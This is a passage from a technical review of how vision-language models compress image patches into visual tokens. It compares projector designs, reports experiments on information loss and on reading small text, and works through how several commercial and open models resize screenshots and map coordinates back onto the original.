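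Averaging beat a projector that can do everything averaging does and more, perhaps because averaging has no parameters to train and Yao and colleagues used only about 1.2 million training examples. They expected the advantage to hold mainly when training data and computation are limited, and warned that strong compression would erase fine detail.

Later comparisons support both points. Fang and colleagues compared concatenation with a resampler, using the same encoder, language model and training data, and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks. When they reduced the number of tokens by a factor of 4 and trained on 8 million examples, concatenation scored 71.73 and the resampler 64.80. At a factor of 16 with 16 million examples, concatenation scored 70.81 and the resampler 70.39. With 8 million examples, the resampler did better at a factor of 16 than at a factor of 4, scoring 67.66 with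 a quarter as many tokens. Limited token capacity cannot explain the lower score at a factor of 4, so the resampler was probably just hard to train.

Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution Meets Reduction*, tested much stronger compression, up to 64-fold, in models that write radiology reports from three-dimensional CT scans. The F1 scores below measure how well the reports identified abnormalities, averaged over types of abnormality. They come from one of the study's four encoders, which produced 13,824 vectors per scan.

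| Projector | Chest, 8× | Chest, 64× | Abdomen, 8× | Abdomen, 64× |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Averaging | 47.3 | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.0 |
| Concatenation | 47.3 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 31.4 |
| One local query per block | 45.9 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| Learned queries, one layer | 43.6 | 43.8 | 37.1 | 40.0 |
| Learned queries, several layers | 46.4 | 46.1 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Averaging and concatenation did well at a factor of 8 but lost much more than learned queries at a factor of 64. Concatenation lost the most, perhaps because its projector grew from 39 million parameters to 369 million and became harder to train. The encoder stayed fixed, so training could not adapt its vectors to averaging over larger blocks. As a compromise, each local query uses attention only within its own block, so the tokens still form a grid.

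These results are consistent with the earlier ones. A report can mention a gallstone without giving its coordinates, so the CT scores provide little evidence of how well a model locates findings. They do show that when each token covers a large area, attention can preserve a small finding that averaging would dilute. Most models merge only 4 to 16 patch vectors per token, and in that range the grid methods have performed better.

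### Measuring what the projector loses

Benchmark scores cannot be used to distinguish information lost in the projector from information the language model failed to use. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the vectors before and after the projector in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaVA converts each of its 576 patch vectors separately, Qwen2.5-VL merges 2 by 2 blocks into 144 tokens, and Idefics2 uses 64 learned queries.

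Their first measure is based on which pictures a model represents as similar. They averaged all the vectors of each picture into one, found the k pictures with the nearest averages, and repeated this with the vectors that came out of the projector. The overlap is the share of neighbours that appear both times:

$$R(x,k)=\frac{|\mathcal N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap\mathcal N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}.$$

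If two of a picture's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 67%. In tests on three sets of pictures, using 10, 50 and 100 nearest neighbours, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of the neighbours, while Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 10%. The highest overlap was 61.6%, for LLaVA with 100 neighbours.

However, a low overlap does not necessarily mean that information was lost. Li and colleagues also used the vectors to search for photographs of the same bird species. The share of searches with a correct result among the first five fell from 21.8% before the projector to 17.2% after it for LLaVA, and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. For Qwen2.5-VL, whose projector changed the neighbours most, the share rose from 11.7% to 26.4%, so the projector made the vectors more useful for this task. LLaVA does not merge patches, so merging cannot explain its changed neighbours. The overlap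 measure also starts by averaging over the whole picture, so it reveals little about detail in particular places.

The second measure does look at particular places. For each model, Li and colleagues trained a network f to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the visual tokens. The error for the patch in row i and column j is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction:

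$$L_{ij}=\lVert v_{ij}-f(\text{tokens})_{ij}\rVert^2.$$

They trained these networks on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and made each one larger than the projector it was meant to undo. The networks had 27 million parameters for LLaVA and over 840 million each for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. On COCO test pictures, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

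They then checked whether poorly reconstructed patches went with wrong answers. They used VizWiz, a set of photographs that blind and low-vision people took to ask questions about, with the region relevant to each answer marked. LLaVA was less accurate when the error in the relevant patches was high, but more accurate when the error in the other patches was high. Idefics2 was less accurate when the error was high anywhere in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. In one example, LLaVA was asked "What is the fifth number?" and answered "18" instead of 8. The patches containing the 8 were among the ten with the largest reconstruction error.

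Captions gave a similar result. Li and colleagues scored the models' captions by their similarity to human-written ones. On the quarter of COCO pictures with the highest reconstruction error, LLaVA scored 74 and Idefics2 scored 41. On the quarter with the lowest error, they scored 87 and 66. Across individual pictures, the rank correlation between reconstruction error and caption score was weak for LLaVA (−0.08), somewhat stronger for Idefics2 (−0.21) and practically zero for Qwen2.5-VL. But Qwen2.5-VL's captions scored only 13 overall, against 81 for LLaVA, and the model was very sensitive to the wording of the request, so its caption scores may reflect style more than vision.

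### What a failed reconstruction proves

If a network can reconstruct a patch vector from the visual tokens, the tokens must contain the information in that vector. LLaVA's low reconstruction error is therefore good evidence that its projector preserves most of what the encoder produced. This is plausible because the projector turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, so it does not have to discard anything.

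A high error is much harder to interpret, because the information may be lost or may be present in a form that the network did not learn to decode. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two explanations, and their results show that the choice of network can change the error substantially. When they replaced LLaVA's reconstruction network with a larger one of a different design, the error on VizWiz rose from 0.050 to 0.237, although the tokens were the same.

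The result for Qwen2.5-VL looks like a failure of the reconstruction network. Li and colleagues rescaled the vectors by their average and spread before training, so a network that always guessed the average vector would have an error of about 1. The trained network did no better, with an error of 1.069 on all five image sets they reported. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much information the model's projector loses.

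The link to wrong answers also has another possible explanation. Blurred or unusual patches are probably hard to reconstruct, especially for a network trained on ordinary photographs, and hard for a language model to interpret even if the projector loses nothing. A more direct test would change what the projector preserves in the relevant patches and measure whether the answers change. It follows from the algebra that averaging discards the differences between patch vectors, but whether the model needed those differences must still be tested experimentally.

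### Merging earlier, or after the language model has started

Most current models, including Qwen3-VL and the larger Gemma 4 models, still use one of the simple grid methods. The encoder-free Gemma 4 has no patch vectors to merge. It applies a matrix to the raw pixels of each 48-pixel patch, which is equivalent to concatenating the pixels of nine 16-pixel patches and compressing them.

Merging after the encoder does not reduce the encoder's computation, so Fang and colleagues moved part of the merging inside the encoder. After the sixth layer, the four vectors in each 2 by 2 block exchange information through attention, and a small network then joins and compresses them into one. The remaining layers process a quarter as many vectors. A second merge after the encoder brings the total reduction to a factor of 16. Compared with doing all the merging at the end, this design cut the encoder's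 computation by 55.8% with about the same accuracy.

Other methods shorten the sequence after the language model has begun to process it. In *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, a small gate scores every visual token after the fifth layer, and the model deletes those with the lowest scores. The merging happens through attention, which can copy information from a token to others before that token is deleted, and no separate step combines the vectors. During training, the gate only weakens the attention to low-scoring tokens, so the model can learn which tokens are unnecessary.

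In Gemma 3, deleting 40% of the 256 visual tokens lowered the score on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, from 84.5 to 80.6. Deleting 80%, which leaves about 51 tokens, lowered it to 58.8. The score on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, fell less, from 78.7 to 75.1 at 80% deletion, probably because a photograph may contain just one sign, while a page of text has information almost everywhere.

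The surviving tokens can be a misleading guide to the evidence the model used. On a set of chart questions, with 80% of the tokens deleted, the gate kept 23.3% of the patches that contained the relevant parts of the chart, while a competing method kept 27.0%. Yet the model answered 80.5% of the questions correctly with the gate and 70.6% with the other method. Some of the information from deleted patches had probably moved to tokens elsewhere in the picture.

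### Merging by content

*RVLM* (Khosla, Kim and colleagues, 2026) merges patch vectors according to what the picture shows. It first divides the picture into connected regions of similar colour, using a standard algorithm that, unlike EPOC, needs no trained network. It then assigns each patch to one region, preferring the smallest that fills at least a quarter of the patch, so that thin letters are not automatically grouped with their background. Large regions are split into groups of at most 16 patches. The projector adds position information to the patch vectors, then uses attention to combine each group into one visual token, with the group's average as the query. The position information allows the token to reflect the group's shape.

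This model needed 21.5% fewer visual tokens than one trained the same way with a regular grid, and did slightly better on average across 35 tasks. Scores rose by 0.9 points for counting, 1.3 for outlining objects and 1.9 for estimating depth. They fell by 4.9 points on InfographicVQA and by 3.3 on ScreenSpot Pro, a test of locating small items on a screen, because the algorithm sometimes put very fine details in the same region as their surroundings. The model's advantage grew with image size, reaching 5.3 points with about half as many tokens at the highest resolution tested.

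Like EPOC's regions, these tokens don't correspond to fixed square cells. One may represent a narrow strip of table edge and another an area of sky, so pointing requires extra steps. The model records which patches belong to each token and keeps their unmerged vectors. To point, it selects a token, then one of that token's patches, and finally one of 16 positions within the patch. This method scored 86.6 on a pointing test, compared with 84.4 for the regular grid. When Khosla and colleagues simply put region tokens into the pointing system designed for a grid, the score dropped to 10.0.

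## How much of the original picture does one token cover?

When visual tokens form a regular grid, each one covers a cell of definite size, which depends on the patch size, the merging and how much the picture was resized. In the larger Gemma 4 models, each token covers a square of 48 by 48 pixels in the resized picture. For a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that square can cover a piece of the original 44 or 175 pixels wide, depending on how many tokens the user allows.

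Suppose patches are P pixels on a side, the model merges blocks of k by k patches, and resizing turns a picture of W by H pixels into one of W′ by H′. The width and height of a cell, in pixels of the original, are then

$$c_x=\frac{Pk}{f_x},\qquad c_y=\frac{Pk}{f_y},\qquad\text{where } f_x=\frac{W'}{W},\; f_y=\frac{H'}{H}.$$

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* gives Gemma 3's patch size as 14 pixels on a side, so with the model's 4 by 4 blocks, Pk is 56. When the software resizes the screenshot to the model's fixed 896 by 896 pixels, $f_x$ is 0.467 and $f_y$ is 0.830, so each cell covers an area of the original screenshot 120 pixels wide and 67.5 high. When the grid exactly fills the picture, dividing the original width by the number of columns gives the same width, 1,920 / 16 = 120.

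### Gemma 4's resizing algorithm

Gemma 4 roughly keeps the picture's proportions and adjusts its size to a token budget $N_{\max}$ of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* prints the algorithm in nine lines, which amount to

$$m=kP,\qquad T=N_{\max}\,m^2,\qquad f=\sqrt{\frac{T}{HW}},$$

$$W'=\left\lfloor\frac{fW}{m}\right\rfloor m,\qquad H'=\left\lfloor\frac{fH}{m}\right\rfloor m.$$

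In this example, the screenshot has a budget of 280 tokens. Line 1 computes the side of the square that will become one token, m = 3 × 16 = 48 pixels. Line 2 computes the area that 280 such squares cover, T = 645,120 pixels. The screenshot has 2,073,600 pixels, so line 3 computes the factor by which each side must be multiplied to fit that area, f = 0.558. Lines 4 and 5 apply this factor and get an ideal size of 1,070.9 by 602.4 pixels. That is 22.3 squares wide and 12.6 high, which lines 6 and 7 round down to 22 and 12. Line 8 resizes the picture to 1,056 by 576 pixels with bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a neighbourhood of old ones, and line 9 returns the result.

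The algorithm always rounds down, so it never exceeds the budget. Here it uses 264 of the 280 tokens. The rounding changes the proportions slightly, because the width shrinks to 55% of the original and the height to 53.3%. Each cell therefore covers an area of the original picture 87.3 pixels wide and 90 high.

Rounding down affects elongated pictures more. With a budget of 70, a banner of 1,920 by 100 pixels has an ideal height of 91.7 pixels, or 1.9 squares, which the algorithm rounds down to one. The banner keeps 90% of its width but only 48% of its height, and uses 36 of the 70 tokens. If a picture is more than $N_{\max}$ times as wide as it is high, the printed formula gives a height of zero, so working software needs a special case.

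The factor f can also be greater than one. With a budget of 1,120, the algorithm enlarges the screenshot to 2,112 by 1,200 pixels. This makes the cells smaller than 48 pixels but adds no detail to the picture.

### One screenshot in several models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its sizing rule and code in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. An image costs one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels needed to cover it:

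$$\left\lceil\frac{w}{28}\right\rceil\times\left\lceil\frac{h}{28}\right\rceil.$$

On the standard tier, neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels and the image may use at most 1,568 tokens. On the high-resolution tier, the limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. If an image exceeds either limit, the software shrinks it to the largest size that meets both and keeps the same proportions. For most photographs and screenshots, the token limit determines the final size. Scaling the screenshot's longer side to 1,568 pixels would give 1,568 by 882, which uses 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens and exceeds the standard tier's limit. The software therefore shrinks it further, to 1,456 by 819, which uses 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens.

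For its recent models, OpenAI divides the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which its documentation calls patches. Users of GPT-6 Astra choose a level of detail. At "low", the image must fit within 512 by 512 pixels, and at "high" it may use up to 2,500 patches. The default setting works like "original", which keeps the image's size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. The service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches.

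Qwen3-VL's encoder accepts pictures at their own resolution, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) gives its patch size as 16 by 16 pixels, so after the 2 by 2 merging each token covers 32 by 32 pixels of the resized picture. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* gives the same figure for the newer Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. The software rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 32 and shrinks the picture only if the result exceeds a limit, which by default is 2,621,440 pixels, or 2,560 tokens. The screenshot stays below that limit and becomes 1,920 by 1,088 pixels.

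The table applies these rules to the screenshot. For Claude and GPT-6 Astra, it treats each documented square as the cell of one token.

| Model and setting | Resized to | Grid | Tokens | Cell in original pixels |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4, budget 70 | 528 × 288 | 11 × 6 | 66 | 174.5 × 180 |
| Gemma 4, budget 140 | 720 × 384 | 15 × 8 | 120 | 128 × 135 |
| Gemma 3, no extra crops | 896 × 896 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 120 × 67.5 |
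| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 288 | 16 × 9 | 144 | 120 × 120 |
| Gemma 4, budget 280 | 1,056 × 576 | 22 × 12 | 264 | 87.3 × 90 |
| Gemma 4, budget 560 | 1,488 × 816 | 31 × 17 | 527 | 61.9 × 63.5 |
| Gemma 4, budget 1,120 | 2,112 × 1,200 | 44 × 25 | 1,100 | 43.6 × 43.2 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,456 × 819 | 52 × 30 | 1,560 | 36.9 × 36.9 |
| Qwen3-VL to Qwen3.7, default | 1,920 × 1,088 | 60 × 34 | 2,040 | 32 × 31.8 |
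| GPT-6 Astra, high or original | 1,920 × 1,080 | 60 × 34 | 2,040 | 32 × 32 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 1,920 × 1,080 | 69 × 39 | 2,691 | 28 × 28 |

The largest cell in the table has about forty times the area of the smallest. A 24-by-24-pixel toolbar icon nearly fills a cell on Claude's high-resolution tier, while a Gemma 4 cell at the lowest budget could hold more than fifty such icons. Settings matter as much as the choice of model, since Gemma 4's cells alone vary sixteenfold in area.

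The ranking also depends on the picture. At its highest budget, Gemma 4 divides a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screenshot into the same 44 by 25 grid, so each cell covers the same share of the picture but measures 87 by 86 pixels. On Claude's high-resolution tier, the cells grow to about 42 pixels because the larger screenshot exceeds both limits. With Qwen's default limit, they measure 57 by 58 pixels. GPT-6 Astra keeps its 32-pixel patches at the "original" setting and uses 8,160 of them.

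The order reverses for a picture of only 200 by 200 pixels. With a budget of 280 tokens, Gemma 4 enlarges it to 768 by 768, so each token covers a square 12.5 original pixels wide. According to their documentation, Claude and GPT-6 Astra never enlarge a picture, so their tokens still cover squares 28 and 32 pixels wide, respectively, unless the user enlarges it first. OpenAI recommends enlarging small text.

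OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image sent to GPT-5.6. At its original size, the image needs 35,344 patches, which is over the limit, so the service rejects it. The "high" setting shrinks the image to fit in 2,500 patches, a 50 by 50 grid in which each patch covers 120 by 120 pixels of the original.

### Drawing a map back on the original

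To place a point or an attribution map on the original picture, software has to undo the resizing. For a point at (x, y) in the resized picture, the position in the original is

$$\left(x\,\frac{W}{W'},\;\; y\,\frac{H}{H'}\right).$$

Padding makes it easy to use the wrong W′ or H′. After any resizing, Claude's software adds empty pixels at the right and bottom until both sides are multiples of 28. The resized screenshot is 819 pixels high, so the software adds 21 rows of pixels. The bottom row of the token grid then contains only 7 rows of pixels from the screenshot.

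Anthropic illustrates the problem with a scanned A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under the standard tier's limit of 1,568 pixels, but the page would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the software shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 and pads it to 924 by 1,316. If Claude locates the corner of a table at (462, 653.5), scaling by 1,075/924 and 1,520/1,307 puts the corner at (537.5, 760) on the original.

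A developer who checks only the edge limit may assume that the image wasn't resized and draw the corner at (462, 653.5) on the original. That is 75.5 pixels too far left and 106.5 pixels, or more than three rows of cells, too high. Dividing by the padded height of 1,316 causes a smaller error, which grows from zero at the top of the page to about 10 pixels at the bottom and puts this corner about 5 pixels too high. Stretching an attribution map's 47 rows over the whole page shifts it upwards in the same way, because each row becomes 32.3 pixels high instead of 32.6.

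On the screenshot, using the edge limit instead of the token limit causes a much larger error. Assuming a width of 1,568 pixels instead of 1,456 places a button at the right edge 137 pixels too far to the left. These errors can look like a failure to locate things, but they have nothing to do with how well the model sees or points. A developer can avoid them by resizing the image before sending it, or by setting an option that makes the service reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it.

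Padding can also take up much of the grid. LLaVA-1.5 pads a picture to a square before shrinking it to 336 by 336 pixels, as *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes. The screenshot becomes 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, so each token in the model's 24 by 24 grid covers 80 by 80 pixels of the padded square. Padding fills 10.5 of the 24 rows. If the software puts half of it above the picture, everything in the picture sits 420 pixels lower in the padded square than in the original, and scaling alone will not correct this shift.

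Models also differ in the coordinates they return. Qwen2.5-VL returns pixel positions in the resized picture, while Qwen3-VL and the Qwen3.5 to 3.7 models use a relative scale from 0 to 999 in each direction, according to Alibaba Cloud. With a relative scale, a developer can draw a box without knowing the resized dimensions. Drawing an attribution map still requires knowing the number of rows and columns in the token grid.

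### Tiles and extra crops

Many encoders accept only one picture size, so developers cut larger pictures into tiles and run the encoder on each, which preserves detail that shrinking would lose. InternVL3 and MiniCPM-V work this way, while Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 process the picture at its native resolution, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report*. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that the first Qwen-VL resized every picture to 448 by 448 pixels and produced a fixed number of tokens. Since Qwen2-VL, the number of tokens in Qwen models has changed in small steps with the size of the picture, whereas in InternVL it changes by a whole tile at a time.

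InternVL3 divides an image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and represents each tile with 16 by 16 tokens, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels of the tile. If the software stretches the screenshot to fill 4 by 2 tiles, or 1,792 by 896 pixels, the resized image has 64 by 32 tokens, each covering 30 by 33.75 pixels of the original. The encoder processes each tile separately, so if a tile border runs through a word, only the language model can combine information from the two halves.

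The order of the tokens also changes, because the model lists all the tokens of one tile before starting the next. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* gives the conversion. Counting from zero, the cell in column $g_x$ and row $g_y$ of the canvas belongs to tile

$$\left\lfloor\frac{g_y}{16}\right\rfloor\cdot\text{cols}+\left\lfloor\frac{g_x}{16}\right\rfloor$$

and has position $(g_y \bmod 16)\cdot16+(g_x \bmod 16)$ within it, where cols is the number of tiles across. The cell in column 37 and row 20 is in tile 6, at position 69, which makes it token 6 × 256 + 69 = 1,605. Software that assumes the tokens run row by row across the whole canvas would draw token 1,605 in column 5 and row 25. On the screenshot, a highlight that belongs right of centre would appear near the left edge, about 960 pixels away.

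Models that split a picture into tiles often also process a smaller copy of the whole picture, which shows how the tiles fit together. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) describes a model that uses up to four tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and an overview of the same size. The overview and each tile yield 576 tokens apiece, for a total of up to 2,880. When four tiles form a square, one overview token covers the same area of the picture as four tile tokens, so both a coarse token and a finer one cover every part of the picture.

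Gemma 3 can do something similar with a method called Pan & Scan. Google DeepMind added it after finding that squeezing large or elongated pictures into a square made text unreadable and small objects disappear. When necessary, the software cuts the picture into equal, non-overlapping crops and resizes each to 896 by 896 pixels. It then joins the crops' tokens to those of the whole picture, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

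If the software also cuts the screenshot into a left and a right half, the model receives 256 tokens for the whole picture and 256 for each half, or 768 in total. A token from the whole picture covers 120 by 67.5 pixels, and a token from one of the halves covers 60 by 67.5. A price in the screenshot therefore falls in at least two cells, one from the whole picture and one from a half, and the model may have used either. An attribution map that shows only the tokens of the whole picture can miss the evidence the model used.

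### What developers have not published

With an open-weight model, anyone can run the encoder and count the vectors that reach the language model. The documentation for Claude, GPT and Gemini describes only how each service sizes an image and what it charges, which may not match the number of tokens the model processes. OpenAI multiplies GPT-6 Astra's patch count by 1.2 before billing, so the screenshot's 2,040 patches are billed as 2,448 tokens. The multiplier might reflect extra tokens inside the model, or it might only adjust the price.

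OpenAI's billing for two older models suggests that the number of tokens charged for an image can differ greatly from the number the model processes. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shrink the screenshot to 1,365 by 768 pixels, and OpenAI charges for the six 512-by-512 squares that cover it. The charge is 85 tokens plus 170 per square for GPT-4o, or 1,105 in total, and 2,833 plus 5,667 per square for GPT-4o mini, or 36,835. OpenAI probably scaled up the smaller model's token count to offset its lower price per token, since that model is unlikely to process 33 times as many visual tokens for the same picture.

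Anthropic calls its 28-pixel squares visual tokens. This is consistent with an encoder that merges 14-pixel patches 2 by 2, as Qwen2.5-VL does, but also with other designs. The 28 and 37 pixels in the table are therefore the best available estimates of the size of Claude's cells, and they depend on the model having one token per documented square.

Google's *Media resolution* guide gives only approximate token counts for Gemini 4, from 280 at the lowest setting to 2,240 at the highest, with a default of 1,120. If the default 1,120 tokens were spread evenly over the screenshot, each would cover about 43 by 43 pixels, close to what a Gemma 4 token covers at that model's highest token budget. But the guide gives no patch size or grid, so the tokens might overlap, or some might encode an overview of the whole image.

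Alibaba is also less open about its newest model, Qwen4-Max, which it launched without releasing the weights (The Business Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals*). Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* lists a maximum of 16 million pixels per image for both Qwen4-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus. That would be consistent with 32-pixel cells, but a pixel limit does not determine how many pixels each token covers.

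## Can a model see and point at things smaller than a token?

On an ordinary screenshot, one visual token covers a cell between 28 and 180 pixels across, depending on the model and its settings, and many things people ask about are smaller than that. Giving the same model fewer tokens shows how much this matters. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives scores with 1,120 visual tokens and with 280, where each cell covers about four times the area. Besides InfographicVQA, the table covers OmniDocBench, which measures errors in converting document pages to text, and MMMU Pro, which asks questions with pictures from many academic subjects.

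| Gemma 4 model | InfographicVQA, 1,120 → 280 tokens | OmniDocBench error | MMMU Pro |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| 31B | 92.0 → 82.8 | 0.131 → 0.201 | 76.9 → 75.8 |
| 26B | 89.3 → 77.8 | 0.149 → 0.269 | 73.8 → 73.2 |
| 12B, no encoder | 88.4 → 58.7 | 0.164 → 0.408 | 69.1 → 67.7 |
| E4B | 70.0 → 54.8 | 0.181 → 0.307 | 52.6 → 51.4 |
| E2B | 63.9 → 44.6 | 0.290 → 0.496 | 44.2 → 43.2 |

Performance on the academic questions hardly fell, probably because their pictures rarely depend on small print. Infographics and document pages do, and on these the encoder-free 12B model's performance fell the most. With 1,120 tokens it nearly matches the 26B model on infographics, but with 280 it is 19 points behind and makes more errors on document pages than the much smaller E4B, which has an encoder. An encoder seems to help most when the print is small, although these models also differ in size and training.

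Lowering the budget shrinks the picture but leaves the patch size and the merging the same. A letter 12 pixels high in the larger version is only about 6 pixels high in the smaller one, and the lost pixels alone could explain the lower scores. These figures therefore do not measure the effect of pooling. To measure it, one would have to keep the pixels the same and change only the size of the blocks.

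Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, tested more token budgets. Their model turns a text, picture or recording into one vector for search, rather than answering questions. Its vision encoder started as a copy of the smaller Gemma 4 encoder. They trained an intermediate version with 280 tokens per picture and 140 per video frame, then varied the budget.

| Tokens per picture or frame | Documents | Pictures | Video |
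|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 46.3 |
| 140 | 63.6 | 53.6 | 48.0 |
| 280 | 63.4 | 55.2 | 48.5 |
| 560 | 67.6 | 55.2 | 46.5 |

Results on documents still improved with a token budget twice as large as the one used in training, while results on pictures levelled off at 280 tokens. Results on video got worse at 560 tokens, which Schechter Vera and colleagues attribute to very long sequences diluting both the attention and the average the model takes over all its output vectors. Here too, a larger token budget means a larger picture.

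### How the size of an object affects accuracy

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, compared large and small details using the same number of visual tokens. They took questions about text in photographs from the TextVQA dataset and marked by hand the region that contained each answer. After they removed questions with several answer regions, 4,370 remained. The answer filled less than 0.5% of the picture in 773 of these, between 0.5% and 5% in 2,411, and at least 5% in 1,186. LLaVA-1.5 divides a square picture into 576 cells, one per visual token, so 0.5% of the picture is about 2.9 cells and 5% is about 29.

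All five models Zhang and colleagues tested were less accurate on small answers than on medium ones. This doesn't show that size is the cause, because small text might also be blurred, badly lit or harder to ask about. To test the effect of size directly, they cut out the smallest square around the answer, enlarged it to the model's input size, and gave it to the model along with the original picture. The table shows accuracy in percent, without and with this crop.

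| Model | Small answers | Medium answers | Large answers |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

With the crop, the first three models did better on small answers than on large ones. The questions about small text were therefore not harder in themselves, so the size of the text in the input must have caused much of the difference.

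However, the crop changes several things at once. The photographs average 954 by 818 pixels and LLaVA-1.5 shrinks them to fit 336 by 336, so the crop restores pixels that the resizing had removed. It also gives the answer more tokens, removes the surroundings and reveals where the answer is. *ScaleDiag* (2026) raises the same problem for methods that help models find buttons on a screen. Zooming in usually changes both the size of the target and the amount of context, so it is unclear which produces the gain.

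Zhang and colleagues used attention to test whether the models had trouble finding the text or trouble reading it. In four of the models, they measured how much attention each part of the picture received when the model was about to begin its answer. Some tokens attract attention whatever the question, so they divided this by the attention for a general instruction to describe the image:

$$A_{\text{rel}}=\frac{A(\text{picture},\,\text{question})}{A(\text{picture},\,\text{general instruction})}.$$

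They then added up this relative attention inside the answer's box and divided the sum by the average sum for all boxes of the same size in the picture. If the answer's box contains 12 units and the average box contains 4, the ratio is 3. The average ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers of all four models, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

They conclude from this that the models usually attend to the right region but cannot make out its details. The result does make it unlikely that most errors came from attending to the wrong region. But attention to a region does not show what information the model took from it, and a ratio above 1 is a much weaker requirement than correct coordinates.

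### Automatic cropping

If the model's attention is already in the right place, software can use it to choose the crop. Zhang and colleagues slid windows of several sizes over the map of relative attention and found the position with the highest total for each size. From these, they chose the window whose total differed most from the totals at neighbouring positions. The model received the enlarged crop along with the whole image and needed no further training.

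LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.8% to 55.2%. On V\*Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs, it rose from 42.4% to 62.3% with an extra step that computed the attention map separately for each block of the photograph. Weighting attention by gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in the attention would affect the answer, gave 56.1% on TextVQA and 57.1% on V\*Bench. Accuracy on GQA, where most objects are large, stayed about the same. Questions about counting or relations between objects benefited less because one window can cover only one region.

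The gains are smaller for models that start with more tokens. LLaVA-NeXT, a later version that accepts larger pictures, improved from 65.2% to 68.7% on TextVQA and from 58.1% to 61.8% on V\*Bench.

*Visual Funnel* (Jung, Go and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the newer Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters and raised its TextVQA accuracy from 70.1% to 76.0%. It also found that a tight crop can mislead a model even when the model is given the whole picture too. In one example, the model called a cropped parking space a lane. In another, it had to judge whether a girl with a kite was short, but the crop left out the other girl needed for comparison. Adding two wider crops around the first raised accuracy to 79.8%, while three separate tight crops reached only 76.7%. Part of the benefit of zooming therefore depends on keeping the surroundings.

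### How small can text be?

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested how small a text seven recent models could read. Each picture showed a random five-character code on a small white label, with a thick red ring around it to make it easy to find. They printed the codes in ten sizes on plain grey backgrounds ranging from 1,024 by 768 pixels to 8,000 by 6,000. For each background size, they estimated how tall a capital letter had to be for a model to read half of the codes without an error.

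On the smallest background, every model managed this with letters 6 pixels tall or smaller. Claude Haiku 5.5 needed letters 4.7 pixels tall, about a sixth of the height of a 28-pixel cell. On the largest background it needed 14.4 pixels, but Claude's software shrinks that picture to about 2,212 by 1,659 pixels, which leaves the letters 4 pixels tall. At that size a whole code may be less than 20 pixels wide and can fit inside one cell. Five characters with 22 options each make about 5.2 million possible codes, too many to guess reliably, so the visual tokens must preserve a lot of detail from inside a cell.

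Gemini 3.8 Flash read letters that were even smaller relative to its tokens, but probably no smaller in pixels. At its 1,120-token setting, it needed letters 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest background and only 0.06 of a token on the largest. Vohra and Xu infer that on large pictures each of its tokens covers a square of about 60 to 70 pixels in the resized picture. If so, 0.06 of a token is again about 4 pixels. A capital E needs five rows of pixels to show its three bars and the gaps between them. With isolated, high-contrast text, these models are therefore close to the limit set by the pixels, and token size seems to matter much less.

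Comparing Claude's two resolution tiers provides a more direct test. On the largest background, the high-resolution tier keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the standard tier. If lost pixels were the whole explanation, letters would need to be 1.74 times as tall on the standard tier. The measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5. On the next smaller background, both ratios were about 1.55, so the explanation fits less well there.

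Qwen3.8's service leaves the three smaller backgrounds at full size, but the smallest letters the model could read were 5.4 pixels on the smallest of these backgrounds and 9.0 on the largest. A letter of a given size kept all its pixels and covered the same fraction of a cell on all three, so something about the larger picture, perhaps the longer sequence of tokens, must have made it harder to read.

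### Small objects in crowded pictures

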